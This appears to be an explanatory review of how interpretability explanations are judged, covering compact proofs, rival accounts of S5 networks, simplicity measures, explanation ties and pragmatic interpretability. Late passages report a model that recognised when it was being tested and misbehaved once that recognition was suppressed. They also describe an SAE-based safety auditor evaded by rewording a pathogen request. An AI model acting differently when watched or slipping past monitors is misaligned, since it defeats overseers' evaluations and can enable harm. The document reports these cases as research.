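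Their low marks for unification, co-explanation and laws are easier to defend. Researchers usually study one circuit at a time, and under the criteria, explanations of two related tasks earn no extra credit when the tasks share components. There are also few general principles about which circuits a network is likely to contain.

### Compact proofs

Unlike the other three methods, compact proofs test explanations rather than generate them. Researchers turn an explanation into a *verifier*, a program that calculates a lower bound on the network's accuracy from its weights and the explanation. The bound must hold even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can only make the bound weaker or the calculation slower.

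Running a network on every possible input gives its exact accuracy without any explanation, but this is impossible for any realistic network. At the other extreme, a lower bound of 0% is always true and takes no computation. A good explanation lets a verifier prove a high lower bound with little computation, because it can handle many inputs at once. Where the explanation leaves something out, the verifier has to assume the worst case.

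Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each had one layer and had learned to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The researchers found that the networks pay far more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and then copy the number that gets the most attention. They wrote 102 proof strategies that used this explanation to different degrees. These are the average results for three of them:

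| Proof strategy | Operations needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force. It relies on a property of these networks: if a network answers correctly on certain simpler sequences, each made from at most three different numbers in the original sequence, it also answers correctly on the original. The sub-cubic proof saves more time by ignoring small effects considered noise in the explanation, but its guarantee is lower because the verifier must assume the worst case for those effects. Further approximations brought the guarantee down to 28% or lower.

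Gross and colleagues found that bounds were tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely, even among proofs of the same length. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, how closely the network matched the explanation accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound. This supports using bounds to grade explanations, but a bound also depends on how clever the proof is.

The main obstacle to proving guarantees for larger networks is that small errors compound. When Gross and colleagues replaced three matrices with close approximations, the worst-case error in their product was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the guarantee became trivial. Their networks also lacked the multilayer perceptrons that make up much of an ordinary transformer. They say the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights.

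Later work has not removed this obstacle. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies another, the need to write each proof by hand, and proposes deriving proofs from a *crosscoder*, a relative of the SAE. Crosscoders trained with an extra penalty preserved a significant share of a model's performance even when the researchers kept only the top feature for each neuron and data point. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reaches the scale of pretrained transformers by proving something narrower. Its guarantees cover how attention behaves under small changes to a particular input, such as whether a component keeps attending to the same few tokens, but they do not bound accuracy over all inputs.

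Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because they reward accuracy, precision and simplicity, and generally need a causal-mechanistic explanation to give a useful bound. They acknowledge that nobody knew how to scale the method to much larger models. Their case on simplicity is weaker than it looks, because the method measures the time needed to check a proof, which is not one of their three kinds of simplicity. For example, "The network attends to the largest number and copies it" is a very short explanation, but the proof based on it can be long.

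### Two explanations of the same network

Compact proofs have been tested directly on rival explanations once, in the dispute that Ayonrinde and Jaburi use to motivate their framework. The dispute is about networks that learn to combine permutations, which are rearrangements of a list. The 120 permutations of five items form the group S₅. Given two of them, the network must output the single permutation that has the same effect as performing one after the other.

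In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued that the network combines permutations by multiplying matrices. Each permutation *a* can be represented by a matrix ρ(*a*), so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their permutations. On this account, the network looks up ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*) and multiplies them in its hidden layer to get ρ(*ab*). It then scores each possible answer *c* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(*ab*)ρ(*c*⁻¹), which is highest when *c* = *ab*.

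Their evidence was substantial. In their main network, two such representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. When the researchers removed the part of the hidden layer that matched ρ(*ab*) for the more important representation, the network's loss (its error during training and testing) rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Replacing the relevant neurons with exact matrix entries lowered the network's loss by 70%.

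*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu et al., 2023) studied the same kind of network and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. According to the paper, the network sorts permutations into sets called *cosets*, such as all those that send item 1 to place 5. A neuron receives one number from each of the two input permutations, and these numbers cancel when the combined permutation belongs to the neuron's set. An active neuron therefore rules out that set, and enough neurons leave only one answer.

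Stander and colleagues trained 228 networks, and more than 99% of the neurons showed at least some of this pattern. They also tested the account with interventions. Reversing the sign of both numbers should make no difference, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Reversing only one should prevent them from cancelling, and accuracy fell to 0%. Under the coset account, the network loses information by discarding negative sums. When the researchers changed the network to use the absolute values of those sums, its loss fell, which they say the matrix account does not predict. They also showed that counting shared cosets would produce the correlations in the output scores that Chughtai and colleagues had attributed to matrices.

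At this point the coset account seemed to do best on accuracy and risky predictions, but its success on these tests was only weak evidence for it. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) repeated the interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results went in the same direction.

Wu and colleagues found structure that both earlier groups had missed. The network stores a small set of vectors, and multiplying them by the matrices ρ only rearranges them. For S₅, one such set is five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. Each neuron uses a pair of these vectors. Summing the neurons over all pairs gives a score that depends only on how a candidate answer relates to the correct one. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input weights fit this account if and only if they have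 both the matrix pattern that Chughtai and colleagues saw and the coset pattern that Stander and colleagues saw. Both earlier groups had described the neurons correctly, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together.

They then turned the accounts into compact proofs and tested them on 100 new networks trained on S₅. The coset account gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound from the matrix account either, which did not specify how the hidden layer multiplies matrices. The new account gave a lower bound of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, and checking took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force.

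However, the new account also guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks. The researchers inspected the networks and found that 45% departed from the account, for example because some pairs of vectors were missing. For the rest, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The failed proofs were useful because they led the researchers to networks they did not understand, but the unified account still covers only part of what networks learn on this task.

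A high bound is better evidence for an explanation than a low bound is against it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their proof for the coset account may rest on unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions, and that turning an informal explanation into a proof involves judgement. The 0% result does not refute Stander and colleagues' observations, which the new account includes.

The new account also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation of S₅ much more often than another of the same dimension, a puzzle that Chughtai and colleagues had noticed. The accuracy bounds do not reflect this success. The smallest set of vectors for the first representation has five members, so that representation needs 25 neurons, one for each pair. The smallest set for the second has ten members, so it needs 100. Across all the representations of S₅, how often networks learn each one follows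 the size of its smallest set, not its dimension. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want more unifying regularities of this kind. This one came from comparing many networks, which a proof about a single network does not require.

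## What do the authors recommend, and would it settle disputes between explanations?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend that researchers agree on a measure of simplicity, look for explanations that reuse the same parts across many tasks, and search for general laws about neural networks.

### Agreeing on a measure of simplicity

Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the philosopher Richard Swinburne for the view that simplicity can be evidence of truth. If researchers all measured simplicity the same way, they could compare rival explanations on one Pareto frontier of accuracy and simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention compact proofs and attribution-based parameter decomposition, a method by Braun and colleagues, as early steps towards such a measure.

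Parameter decomposition splits up a network's weights, rather than its activations as a sparse autoencoder does. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), training writes mechanisms into the weights, so researchers should look for them there. The method searches for simple components that add up to the original network, with only a few needed for any one input. A successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, uses rank-one matrices, the simplest possible, as components and learns which ones matter for each input instead of keeping a preset number.

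One mechanism may need several of these pieces, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses description length to decide which belong together. A description of what the network does on one input names each active component and specifies it, which takes more bits for components of higher rank. With 1,024 components, each name takes 10 bits, so merging two pieces that always act together saves about 10 bits whenever they act. Merging pieces that seldom act together wastes bits, because many descriptions then include a piece that does nothing.

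Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a more general measure. Ayonrinde is one of the co-authors. They require that a reader be able to reconstruct what each part of the network does from its explanation, within a tolerance that the user sets. Among explanations that pass, they prefer the one with the lowest *compositional description length*:

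L = L(D) + Σ L(f) + L(I)

L(D) is the number of bits needed to describe how the parts are connected, and L(f) is the number needed to specify what part f computes. L(I) is the length of the description needed to put the parts' behaviour into human terms. The first two depend on the network and how researchers divide it up, while L(I) depends on who is interpreting the network.

Gauderis and colleagues use a *parsimony criterion*, under which compression helps only if it saves at least as many bits as it adds to the interpretation. If a new way of dividing a network saves 1,000 bits on the first two terms, but its unfamiliar parts take 1,500 more bits to interpret, the whole explanation becomes 500 bits longer and fails the test.

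They also prove that compression always passes the test if the code gives shorter descriptions to networks that are easier to interpret. This is true almost by definition and does not help anyone find such a code. They hope to find one because of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system, though the proofs do not depend on it. They acknowledge that their measure assumes an interpreter with unlimited computing power, which people do not have, and that they have not yet automated the search for shorter explanations. Even if everyone adopted the formula, two researchers with different backgrounds could apply it to the same two explanations and rank them differently.

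### When explanations tie

A measure of simplicity may also leave several explanations tied. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which appeared in December 2025 and has since been revised, makes this objection to Ayonrinde and Jaburi by name. It borrows a term from statistics, where a problem is *identifiable* if the evidence singles out one answer. An explanatory task consists of the questions an explanation must answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and a measure of error. The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest error.

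The paper's example is a network with one input X, which is either 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1, so the output always equals X. A circuit keeps some of the components and sets the others to 0. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the output perfectly. If we prefer the smallest circuit, {A} and {B} tie. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any preference that treats the two alike must rank {A} and {B} equally.

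Interventions break the tie. Suppose that someone sets A to 1 while X is 0. The network outputs 1, but the circuit {B} doesn't include A, so it predicts 0. If X is 0 half of the time, the circuits are wrong this often:

| Circuit | No intervention | A set to 1 | B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| {A} | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| {B} | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| {A, B} | 0% | 0% | 0% |

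Only {A, B} is never wrong. It is also the largest circuit, so anyone who chose the simplest one before trying these interventions would have rejected the right one. The paper proves that as long as some allowed explanation answers every question correctly, adding questions can only reduce the number of perfect explanations, so researchers can't break a tie by removing questions.

Ties are extremely common in small networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also took two logical formulas for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that responded to interventions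 just as the steps of a formula would. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each formula.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match. Méloux and colleagues concluded that simplicity could not single out one explanation. They also asked whether one extra node is enough reason to reject a completely different explanation.

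The circuit counts overstate the problem, because a circuit only had to reproduce the network's outputs to be counted. Many of the 85 circuits may be like {A} and {B}, which a stricter test would reject. The 159 matches are more worrying because they passed a test with interventions. Language models are very different from these networks, but size alone does not seem to remove the problem. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, just the last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits. Much of the evidence for the objection comes from the French research unit that raised it, so replication elsewhere would be valuable.

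The example with A and B is a stronger objection to simplicity as a criterion than to the framework. {A} and {B} fail the completeness criterion for circuits because each leaves out a backup component, while {A, B} meets it. Fruitfulness also favours {A, B} if the results of interventions count as new data. {A} isn't explanatorily faithful either, since it gives B the value 0 when the network may have computed 1. The tie appears only if accuracy means matching outputs on ordinary inputs and simplicity is the only other criterion.

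This defence is much weaker for large networks, where nobody can check completeness over every subset of components. Backup components may also work only in some contexts, so researchers do not know in advance which interventions will distinguish the rival explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that fits equally well until someone finds interventions that distinguish them. In the example, researchers would report that either pathway is enough. This should satisfy someone who wants a useful summary, but not someone who believes, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi do, that the network has one ur-explanation.

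The paper also recommends running an interpretability method on a network with random weights, a check that no row of the rubric requires. The paper's title refers to an equivalent check in brain imaging, a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparent responses to human emotions because they had not corrected for the number of tests they ran. In one interpretability experiment, simple classifiers trained on any layer of BERT, a language model, did much better than guessing at telling positive film reviews from negative ones. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on randomised copies of BERT. An explanation can therefore look accurate without reflecting anything that the network learned.

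### Reusing the same parts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi see unification as a form of compression for large sets of phenomena. An explanation built from ten parts that combine to do fifty tasks may be much shorter than one with a separate circuit for each task. Their example is the induction head, which contributes to many tasks, so one account of it explains part of each. Researchers have mostly asked whether different models learn the same parts, with mixed results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want them to ask whether a single model reuses parts across tasks and subjects.

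A claim that two tasks reuse the same attention head is easy to test, because ablating that head should harm both tasks. If the tasks had unrelated explanations, there would be no reason to expect them to fail together.

An explanation can also unify facts too easily. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take this warning from Wojtowicz and DeDeo's work on conspiracy theories, which connect many facts through hidden common causes. Such theories are usually bad partly because they need complicated excuses for the evidence against them. Calling some component a "general reasoning head" could unify many tasks just as easily, so a unifying explanation also needs to be simple and make risky predictions.

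*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* combines unification and simplicity in one measure. Each component's name can be shorter when there are fewer components, so a network described with a few reusable parts gets a shorter description than one described with a separate part for each task. The paper justifies this by assuming that explanations of different inputs should be easier to merge if they involve the same components.

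There is some evidence that networks trained on more tasks have fewer rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues trained small networks to compute between one and six logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, then did not change significantly. They had expected a network with more tasks to use its neurons more efficiently. Language models perform a vast number of tasks, which may leave less room for redundant pathways, but they also have far more components that could form them.

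### Looking for general laws

In 1894 the philosopher Wilhelm Windelband distinguished *nomothetic* research, which seeks general laws, from *idiographic* research, which describes particular things. Physics is the standard example of nomothetic research, and people often class biology as idiographic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry that interpretability is becoming too idiographic. They compare researchers who count and label all of a model's features to a biologist who names every species of beetle in an ecosystem but learns nothing about how the beetles evolved or interact.

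They say that fields that seek laws have tended to progress faster, but they give no evidence. Biology fits this claim poorly, since the theory of evolution made sense of the beetles without giving biologists anything like Newton's laws.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that general laws of neural networks are beginning to emerge. They call the future theory *learning mechanics* because it would describe how training changes a network's weights, as mechanics describes how forces move objects. Their evidence includes simplified networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly, simple empirical laws, and patterns that recur across very different networks.

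One of their examples concerns the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. The best learning rate normally falls as a network gets wider. Theorists worked out how to rescale the network so that the best rate stays nearly constant, which lets engineers tune a small model and use the same setting for a large one. Other regularities are less certain. Different networks often seem to learn similar representations, but recent work found that the apparent similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

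Laws like these rarely settle a dispute about a particular network. A rule about learning rates cannot show whether a network combines permutations by multiplying matrices or by tracking cosets. Simon and colleagues accept this limit. They compare interpretability to biology and their own theory to physics, and say the physics is too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself.

Laws could help more by testing assumptions that many explanations share. Simon and colleagues list four: features correspond to directions in activation space, mechanisms sit in particular parts of a network, only a few mechanisms matter for any one input, and complex computations are built from simpler ones. If theorists showed that mechanisms in some kind of network are spread throughout the network, every circuit explanation of such a network would become less credible. Laws about which mechanisms training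 favours would also give researchers better priors. A small example is the finding that networks learn some representations of S₅ more often because those representations need fewer vectors.

Simon and colleagues also list as an open question whether training favours simple functions, which matters a great deal for the framework. Many researchers believe it does, but they have described the bias precisely only in very specific settings. Even if training does favour simple functions, the simplest mechanism may not be the right one. In the example with A and B, the function is very simple, since the output equals the input, but the network computes it twice.

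### Usefulness or understanding

Some researchers would rather judge explanations by what people can do with them. On 30 November 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks. The team now measures its progress on *proxy tasks*, practical problems with a clear test of success, such as discovering a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. The head of the team described the change the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025).

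The team's experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is evidence against relying on an agreed measure of simplicity. In 2024 it compared SAEs by plotting their reconstruction error against their sparsity, in effect accuracy against simplicity. The team now thinks this was a mistake, because nobody knew what a given amount of error implied about what an SAE could do. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on a few SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could answer that sparsity is a poor measure of simplicity, but even with a better one, researchers would not know how much error is acceptable.

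Google DeepMind also points to work at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it was good at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a pattern in its activations associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They got the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. They had only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

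Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat usefulness on a later task as an important kind of fruitfulness. That is reasonable when the task tests a prediction. If an explanation implies that a small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving people, and the change works, we have more reason to believe the explanation. The Sonnet result is useful because it shows that the pattern affects the model's behaviour, but it gives little help in choosing between detailed explanations of how the model recognises a test.

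Usefulness can decide between some competing explanations. An engineer who believes {A} and removes A to switch off the behaviour will find that nothing changes. But someone who only wants to predict the output on ordinary inputs will predict correctly with either {A} or {B}. Méloux and colleagues point out that, on a pragmatic view, such a person doesn't need a unique explanation.

Practical tests can mislead too. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector might do very well on a benchmark by catching models that openly plan to lie, and still miss strategic deception. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives an example in which a safety auditor reads a model's active features to decide whether to block a request. The features for the original request concern growing a pathogen. After a slight rewording, they concern workplace culture, and the auditor lets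 the request through. In the worst-affected layer of GPT-2, only about eight or nine of an SAE's top 20 features remained in the top 20 when one word was replaced with a synonym. This instability comes partly from the model, since GPT-2 changed its predicted next word for 21% of these small rewordings.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the original goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can leave a programmer confused, whereas a proper debugger quickly exposes mistaken assumptions. Future AI systems will probably be very different from current ones, and someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will stop working.

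Gao also thinks that researchers can measure progress towards full understanding by standards close to the framework's. In 2022, the best circuit for one simple language task had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, while testing faithfulness somewhat more strictly. However, the team trained new models to be easy to interpret, so the improvement does not show that ordinary models have such simple circuits. Gao says that every existing method still scores zero on the strictest measures.

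The two sides disagree mainly about how long to wait for results. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that nobody could have planned the discoveries of Newton or Darwin by asking what would be useful within ten years. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Google DeepMind accepts that pursuing full understanding is one approach among several, but wants to judge that work by its practical results as well.

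A commenter on Gao's post doubts that full understanding is possible, because AI systems take in so much of the world's detail that no person could hold it all in mind. If Gao settles for partial explanations that are more robust than the alternatives, the commenter sees little reason to call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic. But researchers who accept partial explanations still have to decide which details to leave out, and they may not be able to infer from success on today's tasks which details will matter in later models.
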